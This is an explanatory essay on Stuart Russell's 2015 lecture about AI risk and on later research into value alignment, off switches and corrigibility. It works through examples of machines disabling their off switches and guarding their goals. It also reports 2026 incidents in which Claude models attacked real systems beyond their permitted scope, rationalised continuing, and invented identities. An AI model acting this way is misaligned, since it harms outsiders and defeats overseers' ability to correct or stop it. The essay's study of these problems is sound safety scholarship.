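# Stuart Russell's 2015 Cambridge lecture "The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence"

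## The lecture, its occasion and its video

*The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence* is a public lecture that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave in Cambridge, England, on 15 May 2015. The writer Calum Chace reported two main claims from the lecture on his blog. The first is that the danger of very capable machines lies more in competent decisions based on different assumptions from ours than in malice. The second is that AI researchers, who until then had simply worked on AI, should make "provably beneficial AI" their goal.

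The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge research centre that studies threats to humanity's existence, hosted the lecture in the Winstanley Lecture Theatre at Trinity College. According to CSER's *The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* (2015), the philosopher Huw Price, the cosmologist Martin Rees and the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn founded the centre because they thought such risks got far too little scientific attention. Entry to the lecture was free, but tickets sold out in advance, and the event page, CRASSH's *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence* (2015), directed latecomers to a waiting list. (CRASSH is the university's humanities research centre, which housed CSER at the time.) Three days after the lecture, CSER's *Stuart Russell Lecture Success* (2015) reported that the room had been "full to capacity".

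Russell had written the standard AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig, then head of research at Google, so critics could not easily dismiss him as an outsider. He also sat on CSER's advisory board. In the abstract he noted that the news had been "full of dire warnings" about AI from Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates, and that some mainstream AI researchers dismissed them. He wrote that he would argue instead that "a fundamental reorientation of the field is required".

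### Why the subject was in the news

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had published *Superintelligence*, a book about the long-term risks of AI, in 2014. Newspapers then reported the warnings from Hawking, Musk and Gates. The Future of Life Institute, a research and campaigning organisation founded in 2014, collected some of the coverage in *About Artificial Intelligence*, with headlines such as "Stephen Hawking Is Worried About Artificial Intelligence Wiping Out Humanity".

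In January 2015 Russell drafted an open letter on AI research and became its first signatory, according to Natalie Wolchover's interview with him in Quanta Magazine, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). The Future of Life Institute published the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. It recommends more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial" and adds that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". More than 70 researchers had signed by 11 January, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The total later passed 8,000. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three of the leading figures in neural networks, as well as the founders of the AI company DeepMind and the president of AAAI, the main scientific society for AI. Musk, the 37th signatory, provided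 research money, and by the end of March about 300 groups had applied for a share.

Someone could sign the letter and still think the lecture alarmist. The letter does not mention superintelligence or extinction, and it recommends "expanded research", which is much milder than a fundamental reorientation. CSER's announcement of *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence* blurred this difference by describing the letter as a call for "a realignment of the field". The group of people around the lecture was also fairly small. Hawking and Musk, two of the three people whose warnings Russell cited in the abstract, were advisers to CSER, and all three of CSER's founders had signed the letter.

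Still, interest had spread well beyond that circle. AAAI's January 2015 conference included a debate on autonomous weapons. In *A Summary of the Twenty-Ninth AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, Koenig, Bonet and colleagues (2015) called the conference's discussions of the future of AI timely given the press coverage. According to Chace's account of the Cambridge lecture, Russell hoped the weapons debate was a sign that AAAI was dropping its resistance to ethical and political argument.

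### Four ideas behind the argument

Much of AI theory describes a machine as something that makes decisions, and the description needs a way to state what counts as a good result. A *utility function* does this by giving each possible outcome a number: the better the outcome, the higher the number. Since a machine rarely knows for certain what its actions will lead to, it has to weigh each outcome by its probability. The *expected utility* of an action *a* is the sum, over all possible outcomes *o*, of the outcome's probability given that action times its utility:

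EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

A machine that *maximises expected utility* takes the action for which this sum is largest. Suppose a household robot can carry a cup of coffee slowly or quickly. Slow delivery always works and has utility 8. Quick delivery has utility 10 if it works, but one time in ten the robot spills the coffee, which has utility −20. The expected utility of quick delivery is then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7, so the robot goes slowly. If the designer had set the utility of a spill at −5, quick delivery would have an expected utility of 8.5 and the robot would hurry, even though its predictions would be the same.

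No real machine can work out this sum over everything that might follow from an action. Russell told Quanta Magazine that he had run into the problem as a doctoral student in the 1980s. Perfect rationality would mean optimising over the entire future, he said, which is "completely infeasible computationally". He reckoned that travelling to a conference to give a talk takes about 1.3 billion physical actions, and nobody plans that many steps ahead. Chess programs look only about a dozen moves ahead, estimate how promising each resulting position is, and choose a move that leads towards a good one. People also plan in large chunks, such as booking a flight, and fill in the details later.

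In *reinforcement learning*, a machine learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a reward or a punishment, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The rule that sets the reward for each step is the *reward function*. A prominent example in early 2015 was DQN, a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari video games. It received the screen image and the aim of raising the score, with no built-in knowledge of aliens, bullets, or even left and right, and within hours it was playing better than people. "If your newborn baby did that you would think it was possessed," Russell said in the same interview. According to Chace, Russell also cited DQN as a landmark in Cambridge, alongside Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov and a robot that folds towels.

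*Superintelligence* means intelligence far beyond that of any human being. The idea predates Bostrom's book. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Russell's lecture is about the problem of keeping such a machine under control.

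Futurism's *What is AI?* reports that most AI researchers at a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico guessed that human-level AI would arrive before 2060, though some experts put it centuries away. Chace wrote that Russell declined to give a date in Cambridge, saying only that human-level AI was not imminent but might not be many decades off.

### What survives of the lecture

The video of the lecture lasts about 79 minutes, according to the podcast listing of the centre's recordings, *The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*. Nobody seems to have published a transcript, so the written evidence comes from summaries of the talk and Russell's slides.

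Chace's summary is the fullest. It appeared within three days, and CSER recommended it as an "excellent review". But it condenses a lecture of well over an hour into roughly 500 words and is not exact in every detail. Chace wrote that the last chapter of the 1994 textbook was called "What if we succeed?", while Russell told Quanta Magazine that it was a section called "What if we do succeed?". Some of the vocabulary may also be Chace's. He used "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and "Friendly AI" (an older name for AI that is safe for people), but neither term occurs in Russell's slides.

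The Future of Life Institute published a much shorter description on 1 June 2015. In *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*, Krakovna (2015) wrote that the talk covered containment (keeping an AI system cut off from the world), value alignment (making a machine's objective match what people want) and common misconceptions about the risks.

The slides have far more detail, but they may not be the ones that the Cambridge audience saw. The Future of Life Institute's website holds an undated set by Russell with the lecture's exact title, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*. It quotes a 2014 *Harvard Business Review* article, so it cannot be older than that. The set very probably comes from the Puerto Rico conference, which the institute ran with support from CSER four months before the Cambridge lecture. The programme, in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto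 Rico* (2015), lists an overview talk by Russell with the same title on Saturday 3 January and links to a file of slides. The conference barred the press, and no one could share a talk without the speaker's permission, but the organisers later put slides online, as a forum post of the time, *Slides online from The Future of AI*, confirms.

Judging by Chace's report, Russell reused much of the material in the slides. Both include the description of success as the biggest event in human history, the point about competence and malevolence, the comparison with nuclear fusion research, the hope of learning human values from behaviour, and the phrase "provably beneficial". Krakovna's three topics are all in the slides too. Chace also reports things that aren't in the slides' text, including a comparison with civil engineers and an image of driving towards a cliff in the hope of running out of petrol,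 so Russell had evidently added to the talk by May or said things that weren't on his slides. Points that appear in both Chace's report and the slides were almost certainly part of the Cambridge lecture. Russell was also arguing the points found only in the slides that year, but he may not have raised them at Trinity.

Russell had already given versions of this talk. His slides for a panel at a major AI conference in 2013, *The Future of AI*, open with the same question, "Why are we doing AI?", and give much the same answers. On 4 March 2015 he presented *The Future of (Artificial) Intelligence* (2015) to the American Physical Society in San Antonio, Texas. The talk was scheduled for 36 minutes, and people stood at the back to hear it.

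### Where the video went

The recording appeared on Cambridge University's media server on 15 June 2015. CSER announced that the recording and a talk by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord were online and would soon be on the centre's YouTube channel. Krakovna's notice is two weeks older than the server's copy, so there may have been an earlier upload.

33rd Square's *The Long-Term Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a technology blog post published on 10 July, embeds a video of the talk. The post reproduces the Cambridge abstract, and its quotations are consistent with Chace's report. In the video, Russell describes systems trained "with very little manual structuring or programming" that give people a "holy cow!" moment, and Chace heard the same exclamation in Cambridge. The video is therefore probably the Cambridge recording, though Russell could have used the same phrases if he gave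 the talk elsewhere.

In a November 2025 copy of the page, the university's server showed 1,158 views of the lecture, the most of the 20 CSER recordings listed. The second most viewed, a 2014 event on existential risk, had 655. The lecture's count is small for ten years, but most viewers probably watched on YouTube. No dated YouTube count has turned up, so the claim that the lecture was widely watched remains unconfirmed.

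There is some evidence of the lecture's reputation among AI safety researchers. In *Introductory Resources on AI Safety Research*, a reading list for newcomers, Krakovna (2016) put a 2015 video called "The long-term future of AI" at the top of the section for technical readers. She called it "Russell's classic talk" and linked to two versions, one longer than the other. A 79-minute recording could be the "longer version", but the entry names no venue and there were many talks on the same theme that year, so the match is only a guess.

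Two other recordings are easy to confuse with the lecture. A blog post of 16 August 2015, *On the long-term future of artificial intelligence*, recommends a talk by Russell that also ends with a plea for "provably beneficial" AI. That talk lasts 30 minutes, less than half the length of the Cambridge recording, and the post does not mention where he gave it. The other recording is a long interview from December 2018, which Lex Fridman, then a research scientist at MIT, published as "Stuart Russell: Long-Term Future of AI". Russell's research centre at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, announced it in *Stuart Russell Featured in MIT Interview* (2018). By then, more than three years after the lecture, Russell had turned several of its suggestions into published research.

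## Why a more capable machine could do more harm

Russell's case for worrying about advanced AI has four steps. All of them are in the 2015 slides, the undated set that shares the lecture's title:

1. AI research may succeed. Russell described progress as limited only by ingenuity and physics, and he pointed to an "industry arms race" in which small improvements to a usable product are worth billions.
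2. A capable machine maximises the objective that its designers give it, whatever they had in mind.
3. The objective omits things that people value, because nobody can write all of them down.
4. Some goals help with almost any objective, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. A machine that pursues these *instrumental goals* is hard to correct once someone notices the omission.

If all four steps hold, better AI makes matters worse, because the machine becomes "incredibly good at achieving something other than" what people really want, as Russell's slides put it. Chace confirms that Russell spoke in Cambridge about *value misalignment*, a difference between the machine's objective and what people want. Chace's report does not mention instrumental goals, so the slides are the only evidence that Russell covered step 4 there.

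Russell's slides give "Calculate pi", "Make paper clips" and "Cure cancer" as sample objectives. The digits of pi never end, so a machine with even that harmless-sounding objective can always use another computer.

Instrumental goals follow from the same expected-utility calculation as any other decision. Suppose a household robot gets 8 units of utility for delivering coffee and 0 if somebody switches it off on the way, which has a one in ten chance of happening. Its expected utility is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. If it can disable the switch first, this rises to 8. The robot would therefore disable the switch to make sure the coffee is delivered, without any fear of death. A designer could attach a large penalty to disabling the switch, but would then have to think of every other way the robot could keep people from stopping it, which is the problem of omissions again. The same calculation gives the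 robot a reason to keep its objective unchanged, which Russell calls "goal integrity", because a robot with a new objective might deliver no coffee.

The robot would have to be able to plan around its own off switch. DQN, which played Atari games, could not do this because all its actions took place inside the game.

A machine may also come to pursue means instead of ends, like a person who saves for a house and never stops saving. This can happen when its designers reward the means by mistake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a simple case in which an agent can stay at an instrumental goal for any length of time or move on to the real goal. The real goal gives a large reward M but then keeps the agent in an ordinary state for a very long time. If the reward function wrongly gives even M/20 for each step at the instrumental goal, the agent collects the most reward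 on average by never leaving.

### Competence, not malice

Five of the slides deal with misconceptions, including the idea that machines are dangerous only if they turn malevolent. Russell answered that one need assume only competent decision-making. The robot in the example disables its switch because that gets more coffee delivered. Consciousness is also irrelevant. Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment on Edge.org, that the main concern is "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". According to the slides, an internet connection is more than enough for a machine to do harm without an army of robots, since human beings also change the world mostly with words.

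The other misconceptions make the danger look closer or more certain than Russell thought. His slides include a 2014 *Harvard Business Review* forecast that by 2025 machines would have a higher IQ than 90% of Americans, putting another 50 million jobs within their reach. IQ scores are informative about people because those who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others. Russell instead expected machines to develop along "several narrow corridors of ability", with general intelligence coming later.

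He also rejected the idea that machine intelligence grows in step with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. Chace heard him warn against naive uses of the law in Cambridge. Faster chips are not enough because the work of planning grows so quickly. If a program has two options at every step and checks every possible sequence, looking one step further ahead doubles the work. A chip that is twice as fast therefore lets it look only one step further in the same time, while Russell's trip to a conference would take more than a billion steps. He told Quanta Magazine that researchers lacked ideas, such as a way for machines to come up with high-level actions like "unlock the door" for themselves. He thought there were two or three problems of this kind, and he could see no major obstacle to human-level AI once researchers had solved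 them.

### What happens to the things left out

In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell argued that an objective covering most of what people value often fails to produce most of what they want. Suppose the world has n variables and the objective depends on only k of them. A system that optimises this objective will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and if people care about one of those, the outcome may be very bad. The slides make the same claim about omitted human values.

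This happens because the variables usually depend on the same limited resources, such as money, time or space. An omitted variable has no value in the machine's objective, so the machine will give up any amount of it for the slightest gain elsewhere.

Suppose there are 10 units of a resource to divide between two uses, x and y, so that x + y = 10. The true value to people is ln x + ln y. Each extra unit of x or y therefore adds less value than the one before, and the total value falls without limit as either approaches zero. The designers specify only x, so the machine's only objective is to increase x.

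| x (the machine's score) | y (omitted) | True value, ln x + ln y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

Only the machine's ability to pursue the objective changes from row to row. A weak optimiser that starts at x = 1 and gets no further than 5 is useful, and its designers would have good reason to think they had chosen a good objective. A stronger one that reaches 9 leaves people no better off than at the start. Going from 9 to 9.99 adds less than one unit to the machine's score but lowers the true value to people by 4.50.

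Without the logarithms, people's true value would be x + y, which stays at 10 however the machine divides the resource, so the omission would do no harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), both then at Russell's research centre in Berkeley, worked out in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* when an omission must lead to disaster. In their model, a state of the world, s, consists of L attributes, and people's utility U(s) rises with each of them. Resources are limited, which the model expresses as a constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with each attribute. The machine receives a *proxy*, a stand-in objective that rises with only some of the attributes. It then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as the constraint allows, or without end if there is no highest point.

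The result depends on the set of states that are both possible and at least as good as some level u:

{ s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u }

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes people's utility down to any level, however low, if and only if two conditions hold. The set of possible states with utility at least u must be compact (closed and bounded) for every u, and the omitted attributes must be able to fall far enough. Loosely, the first condition means that a big enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. The theorem holds whatever optimisation method the machine uses.

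The example with x and y meets the condition if ln x and ln y count as the two attributes and 10 is the most that anyone can use. Neither attribute can exceed ln 10, about 2.30. If their sum must be at least u, neither can fall below u − 2.30, so the set is bounded. But ln y has no lower limit, so the machine can push the true value down indefinitely. If a law kept y at 1 or more, the true value would stop falling at 2.20. If people valued x + y instead, they would accept any split, so the set would be unbounded and the theorem would not guarantee a loss.

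Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a more familiar example, a website that ranks content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. The same thing happens with every other pair of attributes the designers could have chosen.

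The theorem assumes that the proxy never changes and that the machine keeps optimising it to the limit. Relaxing either assumption offers ways to avoid the harm. The machine could hold every omitted attribute constant, though it is hard to protect many things that nobody has specified. People could also revise the proxy as they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that this can guarantee steady improvement if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. The machine must also let people change its objective, which instrumental goals give it a reason to resist. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites the theorem in connection with another response, limiting how hard a machine optimises.

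### The objection that it was all too far away

Someone could accept all of this in 2015 and still see no reason to work on the problem. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, said that March that he did not work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. The word "evil" suggests the malice Russell had ruled out, but Ng's point about distance doesn't depend on malice. On this view, a problem that far off can wait, and nobody yet knows enough to do anything useful about it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks also saw the problem as distant, on a scale of centuries, and Russell answered him by name in *Of myths and moonshine*.

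Russell's favourite reply was a story from nuclear physics, which appears in both the slides and the 2014 essay. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, a world authority on radioactivity, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

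The slide simplifies the story slightly. Below the two dates, Russell quoted Szilard about switching everything off and going home, sure that the world was "headed for grief". As Russell himself explained in the essay, that quotation describes an experiment on 3 March 1939. The idea came within a day, but the demonstration took another five and a half years. This is also only one case, so it doesn't show how often experts are right when they call something impossible. Russell's argument doesn't depend on that, because he wrote that the case for taking a risk seriously requires no proof, only a convincing argument for a "more-than-infinitesimal possibility".

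Russell's other reply was the cliff comparison from the Cambridge lecture. He likened anyone who ignores safety because human-level AI is a long way off to a driver who heads for a cliff and counts on running out of petrol. This answers Ng better than the Rutherford story does, because companies and governments were spending billions a year on making machines better at decisions, while nobody was trying to overpopulate Mars.

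In the 2015 slides, Russell also gives practical reasons to start early: researchers need time to agree on standards, governments need even longer to agree on rules, and commercial and military momentum grows in the meantime. He illustrated the point with an imaginary email exchange in which an alien civilisation announces that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years and humanity replies with an out-of-office message.

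By late 2026 the objection that highly capable machines are far off has lost most of its force. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) measures how much the company's coding agents speed up its own AI research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October the agents completed, without human help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models, reached a similar view in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

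The agents are still better at some tasks than others. OpenAI put their success at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, a difference that a single IQ score could not show. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI still sees people as central to the work. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* presents tentative evidence that the agents still struggle with research that lacks a well-defined task. Even so, machines now do part of the work of improving AI, the activity that I. J. Good expected to set off an intelligence explosion.

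### Do language models fit the argument?

Step 2 fits today's machines least well. Most AI agents run on language models, which learn to predict text and then get further training, including reinforcement learning on tasks. Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards behaviour that earns reward, but nobody writes a utility function into the finished model for it to maximise.

Some of the best evidence on how such models pursue a task comes from *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. In each test, a model had to find a hidden piece of data in a fictional company's network. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. None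 of the prompts specified which systems the model could attack.

Anthropic found that the models recklessly kept working on the task even when this could harm outsiders, and that their reasoning was biased towards carrying on. One model took repeated signs that it was on the real internet as proof that it was in a very elaborate simulation. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide anything. This is close to the harm Russell described, which comes from the competent pursuit of a narrow objective, without apparent malice. One model looked for money because it needed a phone number to get further with the task, a small-scale example of an instrumental goal.

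Other behaviour looks nothing like single-minded maximisation. One model accidentally broke its own target and tried to quit eight times because the task had become impossible, but a fault in the test kept it running. In another experiment, researchers replayed parts of the most serious incident and inserted a reminder to leave other systems alone. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. The timing of the reminder should not affect a maximiser with a fixed objective. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which a model carries on largely because it has already started.

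The four incidents do not show that models seek long-term power or survival, and they cannot show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. They all took place in hacking exercises, without the safeguards on Anthropic's public models, and the company was assessing its own products. The finding that the models hid nothing also applies only to these four cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate test by the British government's AI Security Institute, in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the model invented identities to submit malicious code, so that case did involve dishonesty. Anthropic has described resistance to shutdown in experimental scenarios, which it distinguishes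 from real-world incidents.

Greater capability did not always bring more harm, either. When Anthropic rebuilt the security test as a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, while the newer Claude Mythos 5.1, the most capable model in the comparison, did so in 33%. This doesn't contradict the example with x and y, because that example keeps the objective fixed while the machine improves, and Anthropic had also changed the training. The company suspects that a main reason models cross boundaries elsewhere is that flawed training tasks reward them for exploiting loopholes. It tested the idea with a model it had deliberately trained to exploit loopholes of this kind. That model carried out a simulated attack on another company in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models did.

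## How a machine could learn what people want

Even if nobody can write down everything people value, a machine might learn much of it by observing them. Chace reports that Russell expressed this hope in Cambridge. The details come from the 2015 slides, a short essay Russell wrote for Edge, and his interview with Quanta Magazine that March.

Russell's starting point was *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which he had developed in 1998. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning. The machine observes somebody's behaviour and works out which reward function that person is pursuing. Russell's example was a domestic robot that watches its owner make coffee every morning and then look happy. The robot should infer that its owner values coffee in the morning, but it should not start wanting coffee itself. Its task is to help things go well by the owner's standards. Russell said in a later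 Quanta Magazine article that he had connected IRL with the control of AI while talking to Nick Bostrom at a meeting at the German foreign ministry.

In the slides, Russell also proposed a cooperative form of IRL, in which the machine and the people it learns from affect each other's choices. He wanted the machine to start with a broad *prior*, meaning that it gives some probability to many different ideas of what people value before it has any evidence. He also wanted it to be averse to risk, so that it avoids an action that will probably help but could be terrible. Such a machine has a reason to ask before it acts. In the Edge essay, Russell imagined it talking with people at length and exploring their literature and history before it did anything serious.

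Russell expected this to be difficult because people are inconsistent, irrational and weak-willed, and their values differ between individuals and cultures. It was also unclear how much more damage a small error in the learned values would do as machines got better at making decisions. But he saw reasons for optimism. Books, films and the web hold a vast record of what people do and what others think of it, including "who wins medals, who goes to jail, and why". Machines can share what they learn. Companies also have a strong incentive to solve the problem. Russell gave the example of a domestic robot that cooks a family's cat for dinner, after which few people would buy one. He also thought that learning human values was not intrinsically harder than learning how the rest of the world works.

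### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

A *policy*, π, is a rule that picks an action in every state of the world. IRL assumes that the observed policy, π\*, is the best possible one for some reward function R, and looks for an R that satisfies

E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ) | π\*] ≥ E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ) | π] for every policy π

Here sₜ is the state at step t, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The left side is the expected total reward from the observed behaviour, and the right side is the expected total reward from some other behaviour.

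Unfortunately, R = 0 always satisfies this condition. If nothing has any value, both sides are zero, and making coffee, pouring it down the sink and staying in bed are all optimal. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this problem "degeneracy", meaning that a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour. They suggested choosing the reward function that makes the observed behaviour stand out most clearly from the alternatives. This rule of thumb excludes R = 0 but can still pick the wrong function.

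Some of the ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward changes nobody's decisions. More observation can remove some of the rest. If the owner also buys coffee in cafés, for example, the robot can rule out the noise of the grinder as the attraction. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identified an ambiguity that more observation does not remove. They described a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases and mistakes. The machine sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R) = π. For any reward function, some planner produces exactly that behaviour. The owner may like coffee and be good at getting it, hate coffee and be perfectly bad at avoiding it, or want nothing and make coffee out of habit.

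Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't seem to solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Reversing both takes hardly any extra code, so "hates coffee and is bad at avoiding it" is almost as simple as the truth. The explanation from pure habit is probably simpler than the truth, because it needs no account of the person's wants or biases. The argument depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, which has no agreed definition, but the problem doesn't appear to result from the particular language chosen.

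This weakens two of Russell's reasons for optimism. Armstrong and Mindermann's machine already knows a person's policy perfectly and still cannot work out what the person wants, so the vast record of human behaviour is not enough. Learning values is also harder in one respect than learning about the rest of the world, where preferring simple explanations usually helps. A machine needs some assumptions about people that observation cannot supply, such as that they usually get what they want in easy tasks. But people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must share assumptions of this kind, and designers could try to build them in.

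### From a sketch to a game

The slides describe cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in one line, as learning a multi-agent reward function "whose Nash equilibria optimize the payoff for humans". In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. In this version, the machine can have its own rewards, but the designer must choose them so that the result is good for people.

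*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) instead describes a game, CIRL, in which a human H and a robot R receive the same reward. At the start, a state and a parameter θ, which stands for what the human wants, are drawn at random. Both players know the probabilities of the draw, but only the human sees θ. At each step, they observe the state, choose actions aᴴ and aᴿ, and both receive the reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). The world then moves to a new state. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards. Such a pair is always a Nash equilibrium, because neither player could increase the shared reward by changing policy alone, but other Nash equilibria may yield less reward.

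Sharing the reward gives the human a reason to teach. In one of the paper's examples, the human makes two items, which can be paperclips or staples, while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ = 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Someone who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer a preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, a robot that interprets this correctly makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human's own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more. Ordinary IRL doesn't account for this kind of teaching because it assumes that people act as though nobody were learning from them.

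Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the robot can act optimally by tracking only the current state and its beliefs about θ. But the solution assumes that the two players can agree on their policies in advance, which the paper calls "clearly infeasible in reality".

Russell condensed the approach into "three simple ideas" in his 2016 slides *AI: The Story So Far*:

1. The robot's only objective is to realise human values as fully as possible.
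2. At first, the robot is uncertain what those values are.
3. Human behaviour is the best source of information about them.

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell called these principles of beneficial machines and replaced "values" with "preferences". The list omits risk aversion, which was part of the 2015 proposal. Russell's group showed in its work on the off switch that uncertainty about what people want can make a machine cautious even without risk aversion.

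### The off-switch game

The coffee robot in the earlier example disabled its off switch because being switched off could only lower its score. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which the robot instead tries to maximise the human's utility without knowing exactly what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

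Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. The human knows which, and the robot doesn't. Its choices have these expected utilities:

- Acting at once: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4
- Switching itself off: 0
- Deferring to a faultless human: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Deferring is best because the human stops the action only when it would do harm. The robot treats a press of the switch, unlike a power cut, as evidence about what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is better if the robot is unsure whether the action would be good or bad.

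People make mistakes, though. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth 0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.3 × e × (−10) = 7 − 10e. This is more than 4 only while e is below 0.3. In general, if the robot thinks the action is more likely good than bad, it defers only while the human's chance of error is smaller than its own. As it becomes more certain, its reason to defer fades:

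| Probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a faultless human | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4 | 7 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

Sometimes this is the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off switch. It becomes a problem when the machine is more certain than its evidence justifies. Designers could keep the machine permanently uncertain, but that would make it less useful. In the paper's simulations, the robot did the most good when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced that benefit more when the robot had more actions to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds, using several other models of human error, that a machine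 with no uncertainty will not defer to a fallible person.

The game also has only one round, and the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

### When the machine's model is wrong

People want an off switch most when something has gone wrong inside the machine, but the theorem assumes that nothing has. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. But there is a one in ten chance that a programming error has flipped a sign, so that the machine calculates the value as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so nothing the machine learns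 from the human about θ can make it choose the safe action.

The faulty machine ignores an order to shut down for the same reason. The error and θ = 1 occur together 5% of the time, which lowers the expected result by 2.5, more than the machine can make up in all the other cases. Carey found that hard-coding the machine to obey the switch lets the human achieve an expected result of 0.9, but the problem returns if the machine can avoid situations where somebody can press the switch.

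Russell's broad prior is meant to guard against errors of this kind by keeping more possibilities open. It has a drawback, which Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *Human Compatible* illustrates with a case from the book. A robot has good evidence that a woman values paperclips at 80 cents, but she actually values them at 80 cents at weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. If the robot's prior leaves out that possibility, the robot can't learn it from any amount of evidence. If the prior includes every conceivable exception, the robot learns only what she wanted at one minute of one day in one room. Russell wrote that there was no working example of a machine that solves this kind of problem. In *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*, slides from January 2017, he listed safety margins for a robot unaware of part of the utility function as a research topic. This is another case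 of the problem of omitted variables, because some values are missing from the set the machine can consider.

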